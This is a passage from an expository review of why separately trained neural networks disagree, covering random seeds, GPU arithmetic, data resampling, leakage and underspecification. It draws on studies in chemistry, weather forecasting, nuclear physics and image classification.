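- a warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually, ten times as long;
- batches four times as large;
- a network with fewer but wider layers, which helped most.

Even a wide, shallow network with a long warm-up had barriers after disturbances at the very start of training. Weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights toward zero, made training less stable by this measure. Yet in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, weight decay cut disagreement on CIFAR-10 from 8.4% to 5.7% and raised accuracy from 91.6% to 94.0%. Researchers who care about individual labels should therefore measure label disagreement directly.

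### Why studies disagree about the main source

Other experiments have found larger differences between the effects of these sources. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* reports training a 32-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 five times per condition. On a CPU, disagreement between the networks was 7.96% when everything varied, 7.87% when only the starting weights varied, and 5.74% when only the order and augmentation of the images varied. When all of these were fixed, the networks were identical. On a GPU, disagreement was still 3.7% with all of them fixed, and the weights began to diverge within 100 steps.

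Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, studied image-generating networks. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares 50,000 generated images with real ones as a group. The largest source of variation was the random noise that this kind of training adds at every step. When they fixed every seed and retrained 24 times, GPU arithmetic alone typically made the weights differ by 5–6% but hardly changed the score.

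*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives figures for a language model with 300 million weights, based on five runs per condition. The table shows how much of the full run-to-run variation remained in each study when only one source varied:

| Study and measure | Starting weights | Order of examples | GPU arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen, label disagreement | 100% | 99% | 98% |
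| *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, label disagreement | 99% | 72% (with augmentation) | about half |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute*, standard deviation of loss | 93% | 88% | not measured |
| Dufour and colleagues, standard deviation of FID | 67% | 51% | 11% |

The percentages in a row can add up to far more than 100 because the effects overlap. This makes it hard to assess claims that one source dominates. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020) concluded that GPU arithmetic dominates, citing a ratio of more than 80% between standard deviations in test loss. But another source can have an equally high ratio, as the first row shows.

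Apicella and colleagues varied the starting weights, the order of the training data and dropout separately, with 100 networks in each pool. Three of their datasets were tables of measurements, such as acoustic features of spoken letters. On these, changing the starting weights generally produced the most conflict among the predictions of near-best networks, and varying all three factors at once produced about the same amount. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout agreed more, even though more of them counted as near-best. In the spoken-letter data, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 1.7 points across starting weights and about 1 point across data orders or dropout seeds.

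On images, the differences between sources were much smaller, and for pictures of clothing they nearly disappeared. Apicella and colleagues used small fully connected networks for the tables and a 20-layer convolutional network for the images, so they could not tell whether the data or the type of network was responsible. They also used a single seed for each source they held fixed, so all the networks in an "order" pool began from the same starting weights. Different starting weights might have given a different spread.

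Much of the conflict between studies would make sense if training sometimes amplifies differences completely and sometimes only partially. When amplification is complete, any two runs end up differing as much as unrelated runs, so the size of the original disturbance doesn't matter and all sources of randomness look equal. When it is partial, larger disturbances leave larger differences, and replacing every starting weight is a very large disturbance. Summers and Dinneen's results include both cases. On CIFAR-10, changing one weight produced 10.6% disagreement, against 10.7% for all sources. On MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, the figures were 0.30% and 0.56%, and in a network with one convolutional hidden layer they were 6.4% and 12.7%. The small networks that Apicella and colleagues trained on tables may also be a partial case, since their learning rate was a hundredth of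 the one used for images, which would tend to keep the weights closer to their starting values. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments that also differed in many other ways.

It does not fully explain why the image generators' scores barely changed even though GPU arithmetic had moved their weights far apart. FID describes a large group of images, so changes in individual images may cancel out. But accuracy is also an average, and GPU arithmetic alone reproduced most of the spread in accuracy among Summers and Dinneen's classifiers. Image generators may have less room to vary. Dufour and colleagues cite earlier work in which separately trained generators turned the same random noise into nearly the same picture.

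Some of the smaller differences between sources of randomness are probably noise. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so the language model's 93% and 88% are indistinguishable. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that starting weights and data order had about equal influence on accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests a slightly larger role for data order, but it concerns which kinds of text influence a model during training, not the model's answers.

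Controlling one source of randomness rarely reduces the disagreement between separately trained networks by much. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, using the same starting weights removed only about a quarter of it.

### Language models and pretrained networks

Developers often train a network in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from a large, general dataset, such as text from many sources. In fine-tuning, further training on a smaller dataset adapts it to a particular task. Each stage involves its own random choices.

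van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, pretrained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and compared ten seeds for each size. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally similar across seeds. The exceptions were two of the largest models, whose loss had jumped suddenly during training. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. They measured it with Cohen's kappa,

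κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. It settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of four-choice questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

Such models grow more alike at some stages of training and less alike at others. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used KL divergence to measure how much next-word probabilities differed within the same family of models during training. Up to about step 256 the models became more alike, because they were all learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use context and diverged sharply, even as each one's predictions improved. After that the larger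 models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) also found that training randomness affects larger models less.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, the models differed more after training than before it. Technical terms are often rare nouns, so models that agree on ordinary prose may still disagree on scientific text.

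Pretraining makes the next stage of training much more stable. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks withstood disturbances orders of magnitude larger than networks with random starting weights did. The benefit depended on the tasks. Pretraining on a 100-class image collection and then training on the 10-class CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse. Longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two tasks about whether one text supports another, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. They suggest that long pretraining may fit a model so closely to its original text that it becomes brittle, but they did not test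 this.

Models fine-tuned with different random seeds can disagree on many inputs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Pairs of runs gave the same answer for 98% of inputs when judging whether film reviews were positive, but for only 68% on COPA, a small test of cause and effect. Some of the low agreement is probably due to failed training runs. On one task with two possible answers, agreement was 72%, and accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18 points. Three runs at about 84% and two at about 47%, close to chance, would give almost exactly that mean and spread. Checking each run's accuracy would catch such failures.

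Fine-tuning a single pretrained model several times also leaves out the randomness of pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models on artificial statements about the positions of cities, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The models' final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Accuracy on combinations of cities that fine-tuning had not covered ranged from 7% to 50%. When they fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each with different seeds, each model's results varied much less, except in borderline cases.

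Yang and Park took ten pretraining runs and recombined their starting weights and data orders. A run's performance did not predict how well its starting weights would work with another data order, or how well its data order would work with other starting weights. The experiment used small models and an artificial task, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. But a laboratory that downloads one pretrained model and fine-tunes it ten times samples only the randomness of fine-tuning, because all ten networks share whatever that one pretraining run happened to produce.

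## How the training set changes a network's predictions

Laboratories usually retrain a network because the data have changed, as when new assay results come in or a second group fits the same kind of network to its own measurements. They seldom retrain just to try another seed. The seed usually changes along with the data, though, so the new predictor differs from the old one for two reasons, which a little algebra can separate.

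### The data part and the seed part

Take one input x, such as a molecule whose melting point a network predicts. Let m(S) be the prediction averaged over all seeds with the training set S held fixed, and let M be the average of m(S) over all the training sets that chemists might have collected. A single prediction f(x; S, r) departs from M by

f − M = [f − m(S)] + [m(S) − M].

Squaring both sides gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. For a fixed S, the bracket m(S) − M is a constant, and f − m(S) averages to zero over seeds, so the product averages to zero as well. That leaves

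total variance = average over S of (variance over seeds) + variance over S of m(S).

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. The seed part is the average variance over seeds for fixed data, and the data part is the variance, over data samples, of the seed-averaged prediction. Here are some invented predictions for one molecule, in °C:

| Training sample | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average over seeds | Variance over seeds |
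|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 148 | 144 | 16 |
| B | 154 | 146 | 150 | 16 |
| C | 154 | 158 | 156 | 4 |

If there are no other samples or seeds, the seed part of the variance is (16 + 16 + 4)/3 = 12. The averages 144, 150 and 156 have a variance of (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24, which is the data part. The total is 36, which matches the variance calculated directly from the six predictions, so the standard deviation is 6 °C. A laboratory with one training set can vary only the seed, and would typically estimate the standard deviation at about 3.5 °C.

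Isolating the data part of the variance takes several seeds on each of several samples; changing the data while keeping one seed is not enough. In the example, the three predictions with seed 1 have a variance of 43.6 and those with seed 2 a variance of 27.6. The average, 35.6, is almost the total variance, because the same seed lowers the prediction with sample A and raises it with sample B. Real networks can behave this way too. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, networks that differed only in their training images disagreed as much as networks that also differed in their starting weights.

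The same argument applies to labels. Disagreement between networks trained on different samples equals the average disagreement between networks trained on the same sample, plus a term for how much the label frequencies vary between samples. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, networks that differed only in their starting weights disagreed 31% of the time, and also training them on different pictures added only about four percentage points.

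### Nine chemistry datasets

The part of the disagreement between networks that comes from the training data seems to be much larger in small scientific datasets. Prastalo and Jablonka started with seventeen chemistry datasets and compared methods on nine where an ordinary network clearly beat always guessing the more common label. They retrained ten times on each dataset, using a new resample each time.

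| Dataset and property | Training examples | Mean accuracy | Accuracy difference (points) | Labels in conflict | Shared by two top-ten lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI, liver injury | 304 | 72.4% | 4.1 | 16.8% | about 7 |
| CYP2D6, processing by a liver enzyme | 427 | 75.2% | 4.2 | 13.3% | about 6 |
| Pgp, blocking a pump that expels drugs from cells | 780 | 84.2% | 2.0 | 10.3% | about 4 |
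| BACE, blocking an Alzheimer's-related enzyme | 968 | 77.9% | 1.8 | 16.1% | about 4 |
| TADF, a kind of light emission | 1,007 | 80.6% | 1.3 | 12.7% | about 4 |
| MOF-thermal, heat stability of porous crystals | 1,251 | 71.8% | 1.5 | 21.8% | about 5 |
| BBB-Martins, passage into the brain | 1,300 | 86.7% | 1.7 | 8.0% | 1 or 2 |
| BBBP, passage into the brain | 1,305 | 83.8% | 1.5 | 8.5% | about 2 |
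| AMES, causing mutations | 4,658 | 77.9% | 1.6 | 15.2% | fewer than 1 |

Two networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while 8.0% to 21.8% of the labels flipped. The range would have been wider without the selection. On a dataset on gut absorption, where the networks did only slightly better than guessing, 2.1% of labels flipped.

Numerical predictions also changed considerably. On three further datasets, the predictions of two retrained networks differed by 42% to 57% of a single network's average error. For solubility in water, the typical difference was 0.52 on a logarithmic scale, meaning that one network predicted a solubility about three times as high as the other did for the same compound.

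The share of labels that flip also varies with the kind of network. A graph network, which works on a molecule's atoms and bonds instead of a list of fragments, flipped 23.0% of the BACE labels. ChemBERTa, a language model pretrained on written chemical formulas, flipped 8.8% of the AMES labels but 27.8% of the labels in the liver-injury dataset, the smallest of the nine.

Each retraining used new starting weights as well as a new resample, so all these figures combine the data part and the seed part. Another of Prastalo and Jablonka's experiments gives a rough idea of the balance. For each resample they trained five networks with different seeds and averaged their outputs, which should cut the seed part to about a fifth. Label disagreement changed by no more than 0.6 points on eight of the nine datasets. It fell noticeably only for the porous crystals, from 21.8% to 17.2%. If seeds had caused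 much of the disagreement, averaging over them would have removed more of it. (Averaging over resamples did remove a large share.)

That is nearly the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. One possible reason is that these chemistry networks are small and train for only a few hundred steps, so a difference in starting weights has less chance to grow. Another is that resampling a set of a few hundred molecules may drop the only ones that closely resemble a test molecule. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

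### What a bootstrap resample can imitate

Ideally a researcher would retrain on freshly collected data, but few can afford to measure another thousand molecules. A bootstrap resample is a substitute. The program draws 968 times from the 968 BACE training molecules, putting each molecule back after drawing it. Some molecules come up twice or more, and others never do. The chance that a given molecule never comes up is

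(1 − 1/968)⁹⁶⁸ ≈ 0.37,

so a typical resample has about 612 distinct molecules.

Resampling imitates new data imperfectly. Training on 612 distinct molecules instead of 968 tends to make a network's predictions less stable. But two resamples share many molecules, as two fresh collections would not, and this overlap tends to make the networks more alike. The two effects almost exactly cancel for a simple average, such as the mean weight of the molecules, which is why the bootstrap works so well there. They are not guaranteed to cancel for neural networks, and Prastalo and Jablonka had no second set of BACE measurements to check against. The true rate for new data could therefore be higher or lower than 16.1%.

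The flip rate also depends on the original pool. Prastalo and Jablonka divided BACE into a training pool and test set in three different ways and got flip rates of 12.5%, 16.1% and 18.1%. That spread is about five times as wide as the confidence interval they calculated within a single division. A flip rate from only one division is therefore probably not reliable to the nearest percentage point.

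### Shortlists, rare labels and larger datasets

A chemist choosing compounds to make looks at the top of the ranking and may never use most of the labels. Prastalo and Jablonka therefore compared the ten test molecules that each network ranked highest. They measured overlap as the number of molecules on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap ranged from 0.03 for AMES to 0.56 for liver injury. The last column of the table converts these figures into approximate counts. On BACE, retraining replaced about six of the ten molecules.

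Those lists were still good. On BACE, 92% of the molecules in a network's top ten blocked the enzyme, compared with 44% of the whole test set. The AMES test set has 1,164 molecules, about half of which cause mutations, so two networks' top tens can hardly overlap and still both be mostly right. The liver-injury set has only 76 test molecules, so some overlap is likely by chance alone. Testing the compounds on one list can therefore be worthwhile even when overlap is low, but a compound's place on the list is weak evidence that it is better than the many others that just missed it.

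Retraining had a similar effect in a simulated search for compounds, where it changed which compounds the search found more than how good they were. On each of the three datasets with numerical targets, Prastalo and Jablonka started from 50 measured molecules and used a network to choose the next one to measure, retraining it after every pick, until they had ten picks. They ran each search 20 times. Two runs typically shared five to seven of their ten picks, but the best value found varied by only 1.3% to 2.5% of the dataset's range.

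Predictions were much less stable for molecules with the rarer label. In the CYP2D6 data, 30% of the molecules are ones that the enzyme processes. Their predicted labels flipped 25.1% of the time, against 8.2% for the rest. In BBB-Martins, the rarer molecules are those that do not enter the brain, and their predicted labels flipped 18.0% of the time, against 5.2% for the rest. A network trained on few examples of a label has less information about it, and each resample changes those few examples. Overall accuracy can hide this instability. Two CYP2D6 networks differed by 4.2 points in accuracy, but by 10.5 points in the share of enzyme-processed molecules they correctly identified.

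More training data helped only a little. Prastalo and Jablonka repeated the BACE experiment with pools of 200 to 968 molecules. The flip rate was 18.2% with 200 molecules, 14.9% with 800 and 16.1% with all 968. The divergence between predicted probabilities also fell and then rose, and its overall trend was a drop of about 13% for each doubling of the data. In a simple statistical model with a few adjustable numbers, each doubling would roughly halve the divergence. Nearly as many labels flipped on AMES, which has almost five times as many training molecules as BACE but is also a different task. These experiments cover only a fivefold range of sizes, so they are weak evidence about what a hundred times more data would do.

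### Predicting where there are no data

Every BACE resample comes from the same pool of molecules. Retraining on resamples shows how predictions depend on which molecules were drawn, but if the pool lacks a whole type of compound, every resample lacks it too.

Nuclear physicists have to extrapolate beyond their training data when they predict the masses of nuclei that nobody has made. Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, began with a simple case. They gave a network with eight hidden units 100 points of the curve y = x² between 0 and 1, using 80 for training. Within that range the fit was excellent. Beyond x = 1 the network's curve became a straight line, because its output is made of straight segments and the last segment continues without bending. A straight line leaving x = 1 at the correct slope would reach 3 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. When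 they supplied x² as an extra input, the network did far better outside the range, but choosing that input required knowing the form of the function.

For the roughly 2,400 nuclei with measured masses, the researchers replaced the measurements with energies calculated from a standard theory and trained a network on those. The same theory gives energies for nuclei beyond the measured ones, so they could check the network's predictions there. They did this with two theories, and in both cases the typical error was about 100 keV per particle on held-out nuclei from within the measured region. Along the chains of calcium and lead isotopes, the network did well for the first few nuclei beyond the last measured one, but its predictions then usually drifted away from the theory's values. Predictions for one chain stayed accurate well beyond the data, which the researchers attributed to luck.

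They then tried three ways of putting error bars on the predictions:

- **Saved copies of one training run.** They kept 100 sets of weights from late in training. The copies were strongly alike, and the error bars soon failed to include the true values outside the measured region.
- **New training samples.** They trained 100 networks, each on a different random 80% of the data. These error bars always included the true values, but grew so wide that "the prediction itself lacks any relevance".
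- **Dropout.** They ran one trained network 100 times with randomly chosen units switched off. The error bars were of intermediate width. With one theory they covered the truth for only a few nuclei beyond the data, and with the other they did better, perhaps by accident.

Varying the data thus gave the least misleading error bars of the three, since they were at least wide for distant nuclei, about which the network had little information. But error bars made this way are not always wide enough to include the true value. In the parabola example, networks trained on different samples also spread apart beyond x = 1, yet the true curve left their error bars at about x = 1.25 because all the networks continued in roughly straight lines. Pastore and Carnini regard all such error bars as lower limits on the error. The error can be larger because the variance formula measures how far predictions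 scatter around their average M, and M itself can be wrong.

### Weather models trained without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a network that forecasts global weather in steps of a few hours. FourCastNet learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The researchers deleted every moment between 1979 and 2015 when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which is roughly every moment with a tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made another training set by removing a quarter of the data at random while keeping the strong storms. They trained five networks with different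 seeds on each set.

Sun and colleagues compared networks trained on the full data, on data without strong storms, and on data with a random deletion. The networks trained without strong storms forecast ordinary weather and the paths of cyclones about as well as the others, but failed to predict how intense strong cyclones would become. Hurricane Lee, for example, reached Category 5 in 2023, with a central pressure below 970 hectopascals. For each training set, the researchers made 255 forecasts of Lee, using five networks and 51 slightly different starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data or with the random deletion went below 970. None from the networks trained without strong storms went below 980 in five days. The same pattern appeared across all 20 Category 5 storms in the test period. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than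 any in the tropical training data, the networks trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken.

Retraining with new seeds did not reveal the problem, because all five networks made the same mistake. Resampling the reduced data would not have revealed it either, because no resample could contain a strong tropical storm. A forecaster who was reassured by the networks' agreement would have expected a moderate hurricane. The missing data shifted the average prediction M, and the spread of predictions around M did not indicate the error.

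The reduced training set still had plenty of pressures below 988 hectopascals, in storms outside the tropics. These examples did not help the networks forecast intense tropical storms, probably because storms outside the tropics draw their energy from a different process and have a different pattern of winds. But when Sun and colleagues deleted strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the networks learned from the other ocean and could still forecast intense storms in the affected one to some extent. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the network trained on everything. So the training set needs examples of the same physical process, though examples from another place may be enough.

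Sun and colleagues expected other AI weather models to have the same weakness, but results on a different task are more encouraging. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a network that generates realistic rainstorms for estimating flood risk. When the most severe storms were withheld from training, the network still generated storms that agreed with them. The two findings need not conflict, because generating a plausible range of extreme storms differs from forecasting how one particular storm will develop.

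Newer forecasting models are much better, at least on storms of kinds they have seen. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on 178 cyclones. The best, FGN, forecast a storm's position better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. Its peak winds were still too weak, perhaps partly because ERA5, which it was trained on, understates the strongest cyclone winds. FGN and a second model, GenCast, were trained first on ERA5 and then on a more recent weather record with stronger winds, but their predicted winds stayed close to ERA5's in strength. Chalumeau and colleagues did not train versions without ERA5, so they can only suggest that the older data still had an influence.

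Adding better training data seems to improve a network's predictions. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, which is trained on a database of cyclones as well as general weather records. It forecasts storm intensity better than specialised regional models, which no global AI model had done before. It also represents the atmosphere at a lower resolution than the regional models do, so low resolution is less likely to be the main reason earlier global AI models fell short.

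### Leakage between training and test data

The storm experiment revealed a gap in the training set because the test set contained what the training set lacked. Often, however, the test set is too similar to the training set to reveal such gaps, and a network can score well without having learned anything that applies to new cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. It usually inflates the measured accuracy, because the relationship will be absent from the cases that the scientific claim is about. They distinguish eight types, which fall into three groups:

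- **Poor separation of training and test data.** A researcher may have no test set at all, leave duplicates in both sets, or use the test data when filling in missing values or choosing which inputs to keep.
- **Inputs that give the answer away.** In one study, researchers predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it.
- **A test set that does not match the claim.** The test data may come from before the training data when the aim is to predict the future, or from the same patients when the claim is about new ones. Or they may leave out the hard cases, as when a study of autism diagnosis excluded borderline patients.

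Networks that predict binding affinity, or how tightly a drug molecule attaches to a protein, are a well-studied case. Most learn from PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 protein–drug pairs with known structures, and researchers commonly test them on a standard set of 285 other pairs. Libouban, Aci-Sèche and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions*, point out that every protein in the test set also occurs in the training data, as do about a third of the drug molecules, though never in the same pairs. To test how much this overlap mattered, they trained networks on the drug molecules alone, so the networks could not learn how drug and protein fit together. The correlation with measured affinity still fell by only 0.03, from about 0.76, for a design called GraphBAR, and by 0.12 for another called Pafnucy.

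Libouban and colleagues also trained each full network ten times, and the correlation varied by only 0.01 or 0.02, which is stable by the usual standard. This stability does not show whether the networks had learned some chemistry or all relied on the same shortcut, because they would agree about equally well in either case.

Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, removed the overlap between training and test data. To find it, they compared the shapes of the proteins, the structures of the drug molecules and how each molecule sits in its protein. They found that 49% of the test pairs had a close match in the training data. A program that predicted each test pair's affinity by averaging those of the five most similar training pairs reached a correlation of 0.72 with the measured values, competitive with some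 published neural networks.

They then deleted the training pairs that resembled test pairs (about 4% of the total) and another 7.8% that were near-copies of other training pairs. Retraining Pafnucy on the rest raised its typical error from 1.05 to 1.48 on a logarithmic scale, which means its predictions of binding strength were typically off by a factor of about 30 instead of about 11. A newer network, GenScore, lost much less accuracy.

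The filter may slightly exaggerate the damage. It deleted training pairs that resembled a test pair only if their affinities were also close, and kept similar pairs with very different affinities, which would somewhat mislead any method that relies on resemblance. This problem does not affect the comparison on the test pairs, about half of the total, that had no close match in the original training data. On those, a network that Graber and colleagues designed had an error of 1.48 when trained on the full database and 1.37 when trained on the filtered one. The network improved even though filtering had removed more than a tenth of its training data, which suggests that the near-copies had encouraged it to memorise.

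Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Leak Proof PDBBind*, had already built another version of the database that separates similar proteins and similar drug molecules, and retrained four established methods on it. Some newer work, such as *GRIPHIN*, reports results on both cleaned versions alongside the old test, which shows how much of a network's score depends on resemblance between the training and test data.

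Leakage is common well beyond chemistry. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that reported leakage in 294 studies across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list at Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers covering 648 studies in 30 fields. The list can't be used to estimate a rate for science as a whole, because it includes only papers that reported errors, and one review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 studies. Many of the affected studies used simpler methods than neural networks. Kapoor and Narayanan think the true number is higher, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

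Political scientists had come to believe that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan obtained the data and code behind the four papers that made this comparison and found leakage in every one. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. In another, some inputs were stand-ins for the outcome. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers alone. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them, the complex models were not meaningfully better than logistic regression.

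## Why equally accurate networks diverge on new kinds of data

Even without leakage, a test set normally comes from the same source as the training data. Scientists often apply networks to data from other sources, such as images from another hospital's scanner, measurements from another population, or a family of compounds that nobody has made yet. Networks that are equally accurate on the test set can behave very differently on these new cases, because nothing in the training or test data favours one over another.

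D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this condition underspecification. A pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors that do equally well on the test set. Most of their evidence dates from the 2020 version of the paper, so the networks in it are old by current standards.

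Networks can also fail on new data because they all learn the same misleading pattern from their training data. Suppose nearly every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass. If grass identifies cows more reliably than shape does, the most accurate predictor for such photographs relies on grass. Every training run will tend toward that predictor, and all the networks will miss a cow on a beach. If grass and shape work equally well, some networks may rely on grass and others on shape. They will all score the same on cows in fields, but only those that rely on shape will recognise the cow on the beach.

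Misled networks need different data or a different training objective. An underspecified pipeline may already produce some networks that would do well on the new data, but they can't be identified from the ordinary test score. Testing several retrained networks on new data helps to distinguish the two problems. Misled networks all fail, as Sun and colleagues' five storm-forecasting networks did, while networks from an underspecified pipeline give widely varying results. Many real cases involve both problems.

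### An epidemic seen only in its first weeks

D'Amour and colleagues introduce the idea with a standard model of epidemics that has just two adjustable numbers. In a population of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. Each infected person passes the disease to β people a day while everyone else is susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. The number infected then changes at the rate

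dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D.

Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

The solution is exponential growth at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore fix the difference between β and 1/D but neither number separately. Any pair with the right difference fits the counts about equally well, yet the pairs imply very different epidemics. Once susceptible people begin to run out, the product βD controls the outcome, and the largest share of the population infected at one time is

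1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

These three invented cases all grow by about 10% a day at first:

| Days infectious, D | Infections per day, β | Early growth rate | Infected at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 6% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 15% | 80% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 30% | 94% |

A hospital planner would need five times as many beds in the last case as in the first. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early counts by gradient descent, as in network training, the pair they obtained, and therefore the forecast of the peak, depended on an arbitrary starting value. Later counts would help, because the curve bends as susceptible people run out, and so would a clinical measurement of how long patients stay infectious, but more counts from the same early weeks would make little difference.

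### What the starting weights decide

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved that the same thing can happen in linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. Suppose one feature is 1 if a molecule contains bromine and 0 otherwise, and no training molecule contains bromine. The slope of the loss with respect to the bromine weight is a sum over training molecules, and each term is multiplied by that molecule's bromine value. Every term is therefore zero, so training never moves the weight from its random starting value.

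Two runs with different seeds will end up giving the same predictions for every molecule without bromine. For a molecule with bromine, each adds its own leftover random number. The theorem extends this to combinations of features:

final weights = a part fixed by the training data + the part of the starting weights perpendicular to every training input.

The first part is the same for every seed and determines all predictions within the range of the training data. The second part affects predictions only outside that range. Weight decay, which the theorem leaves out, would shrink the second part toward zero. The classifiers' predictions about bromine would then agree, even though the data still contained nothing about it.

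Neural networks also disagree on inputs much like their training data. But the theorem suggests their disagreement should grow when the inputs vary in ways the training data did not.

### Stress tests on trained networks

D'Amour and colleagues checked this with stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe behaviour that an ordinary test set does not cover. Some stress tests score a network separately on subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Some use data from a different source. Others change one detail of an input, such as the gender of a pronoun, and record whether the output changes.

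For photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also took BiT, a network pretrained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. They tested both groups on altered ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show everyday objects at odd angles and in unusual places. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in percentage points:

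| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks were almost identical in accuracy on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Some seeds produced networks that really were better at handling pixelation. The spread is too large to be luck with particular test pictures, which would give a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points on a test set of 50,000 if results on separate pictures were independent.

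Underspecification accounts for only a small part of the failure, though, and most of it came from something all the runs had in common. Pixelation lowered the networks' accuracy by 56 points on average, and choosing the best seed would have recovered perhaps five. On ObjectNet, nearly all the networks fell to the same low score.

The spread in accuracy among Jordan's thousand ImageNet networks also grew on other test sets, even after removing chance variation from the choice of test images. The standard deviation of true accuracy rose from 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet to 0.071 on a newer collection meant to match it, and to 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. With that much variation on sketches, a typical batch of 50 runs would contain two networks more than a percentage point apart. Jordan did not find out why the spread grows.

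In a smaller medical test, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The networks were about equally accurate on images from the types of camera used in training, but their accuracy varied more on images from an unfamiliar type. There were fewer images from the unfamiliar type, which alone would increase the variation, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for sample size. A clinic that bought the new type of camera could not have used the original test scores to choose among the ten networks.

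Researchers fine-tuned each of five pretrained BERT language models 20 times, producing 100 versions. The versions did about equally well on standard tests but relied to different degrees on stereotyped links between gender and occupation.

Underspecification also occurs in models simpler than neural networks. Genetic risk scores, for example, are usually linear formulas that add up the effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so researchers group them into clusters and keep one from each. The choice hardly matters within the training population. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each using a different set of representatives, and fitted them to British participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. All 1,000 did about equally well on other British participants. Their performance varied far more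 on non-British participants, and the rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. Variants that are inherited together in one population may not be in another, so a variant that stands in for the one actually affecting eye pressure can stop predicting it.

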